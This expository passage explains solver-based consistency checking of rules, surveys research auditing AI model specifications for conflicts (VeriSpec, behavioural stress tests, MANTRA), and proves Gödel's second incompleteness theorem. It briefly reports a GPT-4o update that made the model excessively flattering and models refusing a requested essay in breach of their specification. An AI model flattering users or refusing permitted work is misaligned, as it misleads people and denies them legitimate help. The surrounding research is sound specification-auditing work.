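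### Repairing the rules and certifying the repair

Replacing R1 with R1′, which requires deletion only if there is no hold, gives the legal hold priority. The user can then repeat the query for situational conflicts. Deleting the record now breaks a rule exactly when there is a hold, and keeping it breaks a rule exactly when there is a request and no hold. No situation meets both conditions, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that every situation has a permitted action.

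With so few situations, a reader can confirm this without a solver:

| Situation | A permitted action | Why R1′ is true | Why R2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, no hold | keep | no request | no hold |
| Request, no hold | delete | the assistant deletes | no hold |
| Hold, no request | keep | no request | the assistant keeps |
| Request and hold | keep | there is a hold | the assistant keeps |

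This table is a complete proof, but the number of rows doubles with each additional condition. The table can be replaced by a formula for choosing the action, delete ↔ (request ∧ ¬hold), where ↔ means "exactly when". To check the formula, the user asks a solver whether any situation makes it true and R1′ or R2 false. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", so an assistant that follows the formula never breaks either rule. R5 is no longer redundant, because R1′ and R2 allow a record to have both a request and a hold.

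### Satisfiable rules that no system can follow

The table assumes that the assistant knows the situation before it acts. A system that acts over time often has to choose before it knows what will happen next. Consider a single rule for a system that receives requests and issues grants:

- **G.** At every step, grant now exactly when a request comes at the next step.

G is satisfiable. If no request ever comes and the system never grants anything, G is true at every step. For any sequence of requests, shifting it one step earlier gives a sequence of grants that satisfies G. But no system can follow G, because it must decide whether to grant before it learns whether a request is coming. The environment can make G false after one step by withholding the next request if the system grants and sending one if it does not.

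A specification is realizable if some system can satisfy it whatever its environment does. Satisfiability lets one party choose all the requests and grants together, whereas realizability is a game in which the system must choose each grant using only what has happened so far, and the environment then makes its next request.

A drafter is unlikely to write G in that form, but could easily write "notify the owner of a record the day before the record goes under hold". The assistant cannot do this reliably unless someone announces legal holds in advance. The drafter can repair the rule by having the notice follow the hold, or by adding an assumption that the legal team gives a day's warning.

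Tools can check for this too. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave a procedure that decides realizability for rules in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "next" to propositional logic. If the rules are realizable, the procedure can construct a system that follows them. If not, a tool can return a strategy the environment can use to make any system break the rules. For G, the environment requests at the next step exactly when the system has not granted. Such a strategy shows the drafter what went wrong, as a core does for a contradiction.

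### Bounded model checking and the steps beyond the bound

Given a description of how a system changes from one step to the next, a solver can also search for a sequence of steps that breaks a rule. In bounded model checking, the user picks a number of steps *k* and writes a separate copy of the system's variables for each point in time. With Start for the permitted starting states, Step for the permitted changes and Bad for a violation, the query is:

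Start(x₀) ∧ Step(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (Bad(x₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(xₖ))

If the query is satisfiable, the model is a concrete sequence of steps that ends in a violation. If it is unsatisfiable, no violation occurs within *k* steps, but one may still occur later. Suppose the archive runs a clean-up job at every twentieth step, and the job deletes old records without checking for holds. A search with a bound of 16 misses the violation, but one with a bound of 20 finds it.

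There are two common ways to remove the limit. A system with finitely many states can reach all of its reachable states within some number of steps, so a search up to that number is complete, although the number may be impractically large. The other way is induction, in which the user proves that no starting state is bad and that no step leads from a good state to a bad one. An induction proof often needs a stronger property than the one the user cares about, because the solver may otherwise report steps to bad states from good states that the system never reaches.

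Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) accepted a bound in exchange for automation in *MANTRA*, which generates tests of whether AI agents follow a written manual when they use software tools. Their manual for buying hardware, for instance, requires an agent to assign an item from the warehouse if it is in stock rather than order a new one. A language model turns such a passage into a task and a list of checks on the agent's actions, such as "no call to the purchasing tool", and separately writes a small formal model of the procedure. Z3 then compares the checks with the formal model. It looks for a sequence of actions that passes every check but violates the formal model, which suggests a missing check. It also looks for a sequence that the formal model allows but that fails exactly one check, which suggests that the check is too strict. A language model then proposes repairs, for up to five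 rounds.

The search covered sequences of at most 16 actions. Anand and colleagues chose this bound because most tasks need only a few steps and because solving time rises steeply with longer bounds, especially when the answer is "unsatisfiable". They acknowledge that the search may miss disagreements that appear only in longer sequences. The process generated 703 candidate tests in six domains, with manuals of up to 16,644 words. Of these, 297 passed the final automatic audit, and the researchers removed 12 of those after inspecting them by hand, leaving 285. Some of the rejected candidates could be usable after human review.

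### When a verifier accepts every claim

Verification tools treat "unsatisfiable" as success. To prove that a claim follows from some assumptions, the tool adds the claim's *negation* to the assumptions and runs the solver. If the result is unsatisfiable, the claim cannot be false while the assumptions are true, so it follows. But contradictory assumptions make the result unsatisfiable whatever the claim is, which is explosion again. Given R1 to R4, the tool verifies both that the assistant keeps private records private and that it discloses them.

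Developers guard against this with smoke tests, in which the tool tries to prove "false" from the assumptions. Boogie, a program verifier from Microsoft Research, can insert the claim "false" at various points in a program and warn the user if it proves the claim at any of them. The WP plug-in of Frama-C, which verifies C programs, has a similar option. If the tool proves "false" at some point, either the assumptions are contradictory or the program can never reach that point.

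A smoke test shows that the assumptions are consistent only if the solver returns a model of them, not if it returns "unknown" or times out. R1 and R2 pass the test on their own and fail only when the user adds both a request and a hold. So to find conflicts that arise only in particular situations, a drafter has to include the facts of those situations in the test.

Testing a claim and its negation together is more informative than testing either alone. The table does this for the claim "the assistant deletes the record", given R1, R2 and various facts:

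| Facts added to R1 and R2 | With *delete* | With ¬*delete* | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | satisfiable | satisfiable | the rules leave it open |
| request | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | the assistant must delete |
| hold | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | the assistant must not delete |
| request, hold | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | the premises are inconsistent |

The conclusion in the last row follows because any model of the premises would make the claim either true or false, so if neither is possible, the premises have no model. In that row, a tool that ran only the check in the third column would conclude that the assistant must delete the record, and a tool that ran only the check in the second would conclude the opposite.

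Ganguly and colleagues trained language models to use a solver in this way. They had a teacher model attempt reasoning problems with access to Z3, and kept the attempts that reached the right answer with substantial formulas based on the text of the problem. They trained three smaller models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on these attempts, then trained them further by contrasting good attempts with poor ones. They tested each model four times on each of 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks. The smallest model's share of correct attempts rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The largest model had little room to improve, and rose from 97.7% to 98.6% on the second measure.

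Two transcripts show the smallest model diagnosing inconsistent premises. In one, the premises are twelve facts and twelve general rules about seven people. The trained model tested a claim and its negation, and found that neither was satisfiable with the premises. It then tested the premises alone and reported that they were contradictory. The untrained model spent ten turns repairing faulty code.

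In the other transcript, the trained model introduced the contradiction itself. The task was to decide whether Rockie, one of the animals near a campus, is a turtle, given that these animals are all rabbits or squirrels. The model added the assumption that these kinds of animal do not overlap. When the solver found both a claim and its negation unsatisfiable, the model withdrew the assumption and correctly answered "uncertain". The untrained model made a similar assumption, kept it, and answered "false". Neither these selected examples nor the accuracy figures, which cover many kinds of reasoning problems, show how often the trained models catch inconsistent premises.

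### Certificates for "unsatisfiable"

A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check when the solver supplies a model, but a bare "unsatisfiable" has to be taken on trust. "Unsatisfiable" is often the reassuring answer, because solvers return it when a claim follows or when no violation occurs within a bound. The repaired rules were also cleared of situational conflicts this way. Solvers are large, heavily optimised programs, and a bug in one could produce a false all-clear.

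Many solvers can therefore output a certificate, which is a refutation in a format that a separate program can check. The usual format for SAT solvers, DRAT, is a list of clauses. A clause joins statements or their negations with "or", so R1 becomes "¬request ∨ delete". The list ends with the empty clause, which cannot be true. To check most clauses, the checker assumes that every part of the clause is false. Whenever an earlier clause has only one part left that could be true, the checker sets that part to true. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier ones.

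For R1 to R4, the certificate is a single line containing only the empty clause, so the checker assumes nothing beyond the rules. R4 makes *request* true, so R1 forces *delete*. R3 makes *hold* true, so R2 forces ¬*delete*, which contradicts *delete*.

DRAT also lets a proof introduce new statements as abbreviations, so the pigeonhole rules, which have no short resolution proofs, have short DRAT certificates. Other certificates can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to prove that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Their proof took up about 200 terabytes.

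The checker doesn't use the solver's search strategy, so it can be short and simple. Researchers have used proof assistants to prove some checkers correct. Users don't have to trust the solver, because if it wrongly reports a contradiction, the checker will reject its certificate. They still have to trust the checker and the computer that runs it. The certificate shows only that the formulas are unsatisfiable, not that they mean the same as the original rules.

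### Errors in translating prose into logic

Suppose someone translates R1 with the arrow reversed, as *delete → request*, which means that the assistant deletes a record only if there is a request. The mistake is easy to make, and the formula looks sensible. But keeping the record now satisfies both rules in every situation, so the query for situational conflicts returns "unsatisfiable". That answer is correct for the mistranslated rules, and a certificate would confirm it, but it doesn't show that the original rules are free of conflict.

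Inconsistent vocabulary can also hide the conflict. If one translator writes R1 as *request → erase* and another writes R2 as *hold → ¬delete*, the solver treats *erase* and *delete* as unrelated statements and finds no conflict between the rules. Hall and Eiers avoid this by giving the language model a fixed list of variables that every formula must draw from.

A wrong formula rarely contradicts the others in a specification, so a consistency check rarely reveals it. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each of their 64 requirements and substituted them into the specification one at a time. All 64 altered specifications were consistent. For example, one original requirement calls for disconnection and an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and its faulty version calls for the opposite. Hall and Eiers could detect 63 of the 64 faults, but only by using the solver to check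 whether each faulty formula was equivalent to the original. That check requires a correct original, which someone translating a new document doesn't have.

One substitute is to translate the same sentence several times. Hall and Eiers had the language model translate each of 64 requirements five times and used Z3 to test whether the versions were equivalent. The versions differed for 12 requirements. For example, two requirements set limits for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed on a rate of exactly 200. The solver identified such cases, and the model rewrote the sentences to settle them. All five translations of every requirement then agreed. This is a good way to find ambiguous sentences, but agreement does not prove that a translation is right, because a model can misread a sentence the same way five times. The model can also settle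 an ambiguity in a way the drafter did not intend, so the user still has to review the new wording.

MANTRA compares its checks with a separate formal model, but this has a similar weakness because the same language model writes both from the same passage. Anand and colleagues looked for shared mistakes in the tests that had passed and report finding none.

The chosen logic may not be able to express everything a requirement means. Hall and Eiers's formulas describe the machine at a single moment, so a requirement that the pump "stops and remains stopped" becomes a condition on its current state, which a later restart would not violate. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that no automatic check can certify that a translation preserves meaning. Most tasks have no reference translation, and even where one exists, no procedure can decide in every case whether two first-order formulas are equivalent.

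## Looking for conflicts in written rules for language models

Hall and Eiers could translate their dialysis requirements into formulas because most were short and had the form "if *p*, then *q*". OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude govern open-ended conversation, and much of their guidance does not fit that form. Researchers have instead looked for conflicts in such documents by having a language model examine the text, or by comparing how different models behave when two values compete.

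### What prose contains that formulas leave out

R1 either applies or does not, and the assistant either complies with it or does not. Xie and colleagues point out that a model specification also relies on the differences between "may", "must" and "should", and on permissions, defaults and exceptions. A default holds until someone asks for something else. An exception may appear many pages away from the rule it limits. Some passages only give advice on weighing one aim against another, and a worked example may settle a case that the rules leave open.

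Prose has no fixed rules of inference either. A machine could check every step of the derivation from R1 to R4. But under the *Model Spec*, code meant for use should "typically" run without syntax errors, and no mechanical rule determines which exceptions are acceptable. A refutation of a prose rule set therefore depends on the judgment of careful readers, who sometimes disagree.

A conflict between instructions in prose does less damage in one respect than a contradiction between formulas. Contradictory formulas imply every statement, but a person or a language model that meets two conflicting instructions about code will not conclude that it may disclose private records. The harm stays close to the situations where the instructions conflict. In those situations, developers who train a model on the text may reward opposite answers to similar prompts.

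A document's risk of conflicting with itself also depends on how much it prescribes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. A text that leaves a decision to good judgement is hard to prove inconsistent, because some behaviour nearly always fits it. For the same reason, testers have less basis for deciding whether an answer was wrong.

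### How a ranking settles conflicts between levels

OpenAI assigns each section of the *Model Spec* to one of five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Developers here are the customers who build products on OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz notes that only the document itself can contain root-level instructions, that users can override a user-level principle by asking explicitly, and that context alone can override a guideline.

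Suppose R1, the rule about deletion requests, is at user level and R2, the rule about legal holds, is at root level. When someone requests the deletion of a record under hold, R2 prevails and the assistant keeps the record. R2 overrides R1 only in that situation, so the ranked pair requires exactly what R1′ and R2 require. The drafter gets the effect of an exception without foreseeing the case, and the ranking does the same for every other pair of rules at different levels. The ranking does not guarantee that the right rule prevails. If the drafter swapped the two levels, every situation would still have a permitted action, but the assistant would destroy evidence.

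If R1 and R2 are at the same level, the ranking does not resolve their conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes a further tie-break for instructions of equal rank in the February 2025 version, under which explicit instructions prevail over implicit ones and later instructions over earlier ones. This works for messages in a conversation, but it rarely helps with two principles in the document, because they are usually both explicit and took effect together.

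### How VeriSpec searches the text

Xie and colleagues built a tool called VeriSpec to look for conflicts within a level. It treats each rule as a precondition P, which determines when the rule applies, and a postcondition Q, which the assistant's behaviour must then satisfy. Two rules at the same level are inconsistent if

∃s (P₁(s) ∧ P₂(s) ∧ ∀a ¬(Q₁(s, a) ∧ Q₂(s, a))),

where *s* ranges over feasible situations and *a* over possible behaviours. This is the situational conflict of the record-keeping example, applied to two rules at a time and read in context.

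The tool works in three stages:

1. **Extracting the rules.** The *Model Spec* already had 279 labels marking individual principles. Xie and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add 126 more and to write out the precondition and postcondition of each of the resulting 405 rules. Each rule keeps its level and its context, meaning the examples, definitions, exceptions and advice on trade-offs that bear on it.
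2. **Grouping them.** The 405 rules form 81,810 pairs, and most pairs concern unrelated behaviour. The tool sorts the rules into 45 topics, such as output format or resisting pressure to agree, and links rules that share a topic, a subsection, an example or a cross-reference. It then forms 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules, with every rule in a group at the same level.
3. **Checking each group.** A language model, Claude Opus 5, examines the rules in a group together with their context. To report a conflict, it must describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply, argue that no behaviour satisfies both, and show that the context does not settle the matter.

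Xie and colleagues ran the third stage on the version of 18 August 2026. They made five passes over 32 groups, a total of 160 requests, which produced 17 reports. Merging duplicates left 13 candidate conflicts. Two reviewers judged each candidate independently, then discussed their disagreements. They accepted five, a precision of 38.5%. Running the tool cost $55.62, or $11.12 per accepted conflict, not counting the reviewers' time. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions.

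The table breaks the results down by level. The ranking settles conflicts between levels, which leaves 27,589 pairs, about a third of the total.

| Level | Rules | Pairs within the level | Groups | Accepted conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 190 | 17,955 | 14 | 0 |
| System | 15 | 105 | 1 | 1 |
| Developer | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| User | 87 | 3,741 | 8 | 4 |
| Guideline | 108 | 5,778 | 8 | 0 |

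### Two of the five conflicts

The first conflict concerns code. One user-level rule requires an assistant that transforms a text to change only what it was asked to change. Another requires that code meant for use typically be free of syntax errors. Suppose a user pastes in a function with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code in return. If the assistant leaves the error, the code will not run, but if it corrects the error, it makes a change the user did not request. It cannot explain the problem outside the code, because the user asked for code alone. Xie and colleagues found nothing in the context that gives either rule priority. A reader who thinks "typically" excuses code that arrived broken would see no conflict.

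In the second case, a developer asks for a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", and another program will read the output. One user-level rule requires the assistant to follow such instructions without comment when a program will read the output. Another requires it to point out false premises in a request. The assistant therefore breaks the first rule if it warns that the sentence is false, and the second if it doesn't. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August version had just clarified how assistants should handle false premises, but the reviewers read the clarified text as not covering this situation.

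One could dispute this case too. The developer asked only for the translation, and a developer's instruction outranks a user-level rule, so the conflict exists only if that request does not count as an instruction to leave out the warning. One could also argue that a sentence to be translated is not a premise of the request.

Two of the others have the same structure. A local law might require the assistant to omit some information and forbid it to mention the omission, while a rule in the *Model Spec* requires it to disclose any omission made for legal reasons. That situation is feasible only if such a law exists. A user might also ask for a fictional monologue in favour of slavery, while one rule requires a clear statement that such abuses are wrong and another forbids imposing a view on creative work.

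Unlike the others, the fifth case does not strictly meet Xie and colleagues' definition. A user describes conduct that endangers her child and then asks the assistant to tell her that she isn't a bad mother. One rule permits polite answers that avoid making worries about self-image worse, and another forbids flattery. These rules push the assistant toward opposite answers, but because the first only grants permission, an assistant that declines to reassure her obeys both.

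### Which part of the method does the work

Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods to find out what each stage contributes. All used Claude Opus 5 for five passes. In the table, "argument required" means the model had to supply the situation and reasoning described in the third stage.

| Method | Reports | Accepted | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, coding agent | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 |
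| Whole text, single prompt | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
| Text of each section, argument required | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| Rules grouped by section, argument required | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, no argument required | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

The fifth method, plain detection, differs from VeriSpec only in asking the model to report inconsistent pairs and explain them freely. Reviewers accepted three of its 221 reports, so they had to read about 74 reports for each genuine conflict, compared with fewer than three for VeriSpec. In most of the false reports, the model had overlooked an exception, a worked example, the ranking or a response that satisfied both rules. For instance, one of the whole-text methods reported a conflict between the permission to transform a user's text and the bans on certain content, although the passage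 granting the permission addresses that case.

The two section-based methods found only the conflict about legal omissions, whose two rules are in the same section. They missed the conflict about code, whose rules are in different sections.

The experiment is strong evidence that requiring an argument reduces false reports. It is much weaker evidence that the requirement helps find more real conflicts, because five accepted conflicts against three is a small difference.

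### Comparing models instead of examining the text

A year earlier, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from behaviour. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and sampled 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. For each request, the researchers also generated two variants in which the user leans towards one of the values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete outputs, more than 410,000 requests remained.

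Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used automated matching to place each model's answer on the scale. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement. Their threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, the standard deviation when six models score 1 and the other six score 4. In a subset of 300,000 varied requests, most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

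To link disagreement between models to defects in the text, Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the *Model Spec* of the time, and took the majority verdict. All five answers failed for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but for 5.1% of those on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. Within this second group, the rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. In such cases, the researchers often found that the principle of assuming good intentions clashed with the restrictions on dangerous content, so a model would break one of them whether it supplied the information or refused.

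These percentages are stronger evidence that a situation has no conflict than that it has one. A single compliant answer proves that a situation has a permitted action. So if the judges were right, at least 94.9% of the strongly disputed requests involve no situational conflict, because at least one of the five answers to each request passed. Five failures don't prove a conflict, since a sixth answer might have complied, just as failing to find a derivation doesn't prove that none exists. VeriSpec, by contrast, requires an argument that covers every possible answer.

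The judges often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the figure of 9.7% rises to 49.4%. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Given the same rules about factual accuracy, OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it for leaving out well-established theories.

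Xie and colleagues object to behavioural tests because models can disagree over a sound text and agree over a flawed one, and the same objection applies here. OpenAI revises its models and the *Model Spec* on separate schedules, and outsiders do not know which version a given model was trained on. Models also break rules. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, note that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the *Model Spec* already prohibited. In OpenAI's own evaluations, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 80% for o3, two of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Some of the unanimous failures may therefore be ordinary violations of a rule that the models could have followed.

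Looking only for disagreement between models can also miss a tension between rules, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. They hardly disagreed, but in the compliance check the judges found that the refusals broke rules about presenting any point of view. The researchers see a tension between those rules and the ones about accuracy.

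Behavioural tests can show where written rules leave too much unspecified. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, and the judges accepted every answer. But some models added safety advice while others only refused, and the *Model Spec* gave no reason to prefer either response. Disagreements between judges also point to wording that needs a definition or an example. Behavioural testing also generates hundreds of thousands of situations, and a tool like VeriSpec could examine the ones where every answer failed.

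### What an audit that finds nothing establishes

An accepted conflict is easy to act on because the drafter has only two rules and one situation to consider. The drafter can either accept the argument or find a behaviour that satisfies both rules. The argument shows that the rules conflict as the reviewers interpreted them. If OpenAI meant "typically" to excuse code that arrived broken, the drafter may still want to add a sentence saying so.

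The absence of a report is much weaker evidence than a report. Precision measures what share of a tool's reports are correct, but measuring how many conflicts the tool misses would require a complete list of the conflicts in the document, which no one has. Xie and colleagues therefore report precision and cost, but no rate of missed conflicts. One could estimate that rate by planting conflicts in the text and counting how many the tool finds, as Khoja and colleagues did with their contract, but the estimate would apply only to conflicts like the planted ones.

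No candidate conflict among the 190 root-level rules survived review, but this does not show that these rules, the most important part of the document, are free of conflict. The tool put them into 14 groups of at most 26, and a group of 26 contains 325 pairs. At most 4,550 of the 17,955 root-level pairs can have appeared together in a group, so Claude Opus 5 never compared about three-quarters of the pairs within a group. Most of those pairs surely concern unrelated behaviour, but the two rules in the conflict about code also govern different aspects of behaviour, and the reviewers accepted that conflict.

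The definition also covers only two rules at a time. Suppose one rule limits a reply to 20 words, a second requires a 12-word disclaimer, and a third requires the assistant to quote the user's 12-word request. A reply can satisfy any two of these rules, but not all three.

There is some evidence that further passes would have found more candidates. Xie and colleagues report that the count levelled off at the fifth pass, but they did not run a sixth. The 17 reports described 13 distinct candidates, so at least nine candidates were reported only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a rough statistical rule, takes the share of such one-off reports as the chance that the next report will describe a new candidate. That chance is at least 9 in 17 here, though many new candidates would presumably fail review as well.

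For some root-level rules, a direct argument works better than the audit. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists root-level prohibitions, including those on facilitating violence, creating weapons of mass destruction, and mass surveillance. An assistant that refuses a request obeys all of these at once, so no request can bring them into conflict. This argument covers every situation, but it doesn't apply to root-level rules that require the assistant to do something.

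OpenAI has since replaced the version that Xie and colleagues audited. It reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a feed of OpenAI's announcements, lists no later revision up to 24 November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also updated the explanation of how to resolve conflicts between instructions and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. Its summary does not mention any of the five conflicts, so someone would have to check each against the new wording.

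Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the ranking of levels essentially unchanged, but OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects from root level to user level. The principle used to override every user-level rule but now has the same rank as those rules, so the ranking no longer resolves conflicts between them. The August audit never compared them. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new worked examples have obvious answers and give no guidance in difficult cases. VeriSpec checks such examples, along with other context, before it reports a conflict, but the obvious ones are unlikely to resolve one.

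## Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

The reviewers of the *Model Spec* could not prove that it contains no further conflicts, partly because English has no fixed rules of inference. A formal theory has such rules, so its consistency is an exact mathematical claim. If the theory is about numbers, one can write this claim in the theory's own language. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, goes further by stating when a theory can prove that its own proofs of a sentence are reliable.

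Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. In its modern form, it states that every consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, John von Neumann was in the audience and wrote to Gödel on 20 November about a corollary, that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel had found it too, but his 1931 paper only outlined a proof. The first detailed proof appeared in 1939, in a textbook by Hilbert and Paul Bernays.

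### Coding formulas and derivations as numbers

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, "the number after" (S), addition, multiplication and equality. Its axioms are a few basic facts about these, together with induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every number has it. PA has a separate induction axiom for each formula that defines a property, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

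PA has no vocabulary for formulas or derivations. Gödel's solution was to give each of them a number. Many schemes work, as long as a program can convert in both directions. In one simple scheme, the symbols 0, =, S and ¬ have the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. To code a string of symbols, use their numbers as exponents on successive primes and multiply the results:

- "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90.
- "¬ 0 = 0" becomes 2⁴ × 3¹ × 5² × 7¹ = 8,400.

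Every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, so anyone can recover the string from its code. A derivation is a list of formulas, so the same method codes it, using the codes of its lines as exponents. The derivation whose only line is "0 = 0" has the code 2⁹⁰, a number with 28 digits.

Facts about symbols now correspond to facts about numbers. In this scheme, a formula begins with "0" exactly when its code is even but not divisible by 4, and negating "0 = 0" corresponds to calculating the code 8,400 from the code 90. Checking whether a list of formulas is a derivation in a theory T is a longer calculation of the same sort. PA can express all such calculations using only addition and multiplication. Smith (2009) explains in *Back to Basics* that the tricky part is handling finite sequences, which Gödel did with a formula that extracts any entry of a sequence from a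 code number.

The result is a formula Prf(y, x), which is true exactly when *y* codes a derivation in T of the formula with code *x*. If a particular number codes a derivation of a sentence φ, T can prove this by working through the calculation, and if the number does not, T can prove that too. Two definitions complete the translation:

- **□φ** is the sentence "there is a *y* such that Prf(y, the code of φ)". It is true exactly when T proves φ.
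- **Con(T)** is the sentence ¬□⊥, where ⊥ stands for the false equation 0 = 1. It is true exactly when T is consistent.

□φ is a Σ1 sentence and Con(T) is a Π1 sentence. If T is consistent, it proves for each number separately that the number does not code a derivation of ⊥. The second theorem shows that T does not prove Con(T), the single sentence that covers all numbers.

### Three conditions on the provability predicate

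The proof uses only three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because any derivation of φ has a numerical code, and T can prove by calculation that this number codes a derivation of φ. D2 holds because joining a derivation of φ → ψ to a derivation of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a derivation of ψ, and T can prove that the corresponding operation on codes always works.

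D3 is the hardest to establish, because T itself has to prove that the reasoning behind D1 is correct. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimates that this takes about a dozen pages. Löb added D3 to the conditions of Hilbert and Bernays, and *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) shows how it follows from theirs. If a calculation gives a certain result for some number, T can prove that it does, and T can also prove this general fact about itself. Since □φ means only that some number gives the right result in a particular calculation, T proves that □φ implies □□φ.

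D1 applies only to sentences that T proves. It does not allow T to infer φ → □φ for an arbitrary φ, which would amount to claiming that every true sentence has a proof.

### A sentence equivalent to its own unprovability

Gödel's proof needs a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G. A definition of G that mentioned G would be circular, so he constructed it indirectly:

1. Take any formula F(x) with one free variable, and let *f* be its code. Replacing *x* with the numeral for *f* gives the sentence F(f), called the diagonalisation of F(x). A program can compute the code of F(f) from *f*.
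2. Let D(x) be the formula "T does not prove the diagonalisation of the formula with code *x*".
3. Let *d* be the code of D(x), and let G be the sentence D(d).
4. G is then the diagonalisation of the formula with code *d*. So G is true exactly when T does not prove G.

T can carry out the calculation in step 4, so it proves G ↔ ¬□G. The same construction works for any other property the language can express.

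The construction guarantees that G and ¬□G have the same truth value, which is all the proof needs. It doesn't guarantee that they have the same meaning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking too literally the common description of G as a sentence that asserts its own unprovability.

A consistent T does not prove G. If it did, it would also prove □G, by D1, and ¬□G, by G ↔ ¬□G. The second theorem uses this half of the first incompleteness theorem.

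### Proof of the second theorem

The argument just given is elementary, and T can reproduce it. Each line below is a theorem of T:

1. G ↔ ¬□G (construction of G)
2. G → (□G → ⊥) (from 1)
3. □(G → (□G → ⊥)) (from 2, by D1)
4. □G → □(□G → ⊥) (from 3, by D2)
5. □G → (□□G → □⊥) (from 4, by D2)
6. □G → □□G (D3)
7. □G → □⊥ (from 5 and 6)
8. ¬□⊥ → ¬□G (from 7)
9. Con(T) → G (from 8 and 1, since Con(T) is ¬□⊥)

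Suppose T proves Con(T). By line 9, T also proves G. But a consistent T does not prove G, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

T also proves the converse of line 9. A theory that proves ⊥ proves everything, including G, so T proves □⊥ → □G and hence G → Con(T). T therefore proves that Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to Con(T), a much more natural sentence.

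### What the theorem requires

The theorem has three hypotheses besides the consistency of T.

**An algorithm can list the axioms of T.** The construction of □ above relies on checking derivations mechanically, which would be impossible without such an algorithm. The set of *all* true sentences of arithmetic is consistent and contains Con(PA), but no algorithm lists it.

**T contains enough arithmetic.** The first incompleteness theorem needs only Q, the weak, induction-free theory behind Church's result. The standard proof of the second theorem needs some induction to establish D3. Smith shows that Q plus induction for Σ1 formulas is enough. Q alone cannot prove the derivability conditions. It does not prove a natural statement of its own consistency either, but that result needs a different proof, and logicians have disputed whether any sentence of so weak a theory really expresses consistency.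 T need not be about numbers, as long as one can translate enough arithmetic into it. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, qualifies because sets can represent numbers.

**The provability predicate is a standard one.** It has to be true of exactly the sentences that T proves and satisfy D1 to D3. The three conditions alone do not ensure that a formula expresses provability. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out in an exercise that the formula "*x* is the code of a sentence" satisfies all three in PA. For that formula, the theorem implies only the uninteresting fact that PA does not prove that "0 = 1" is not a sentence.

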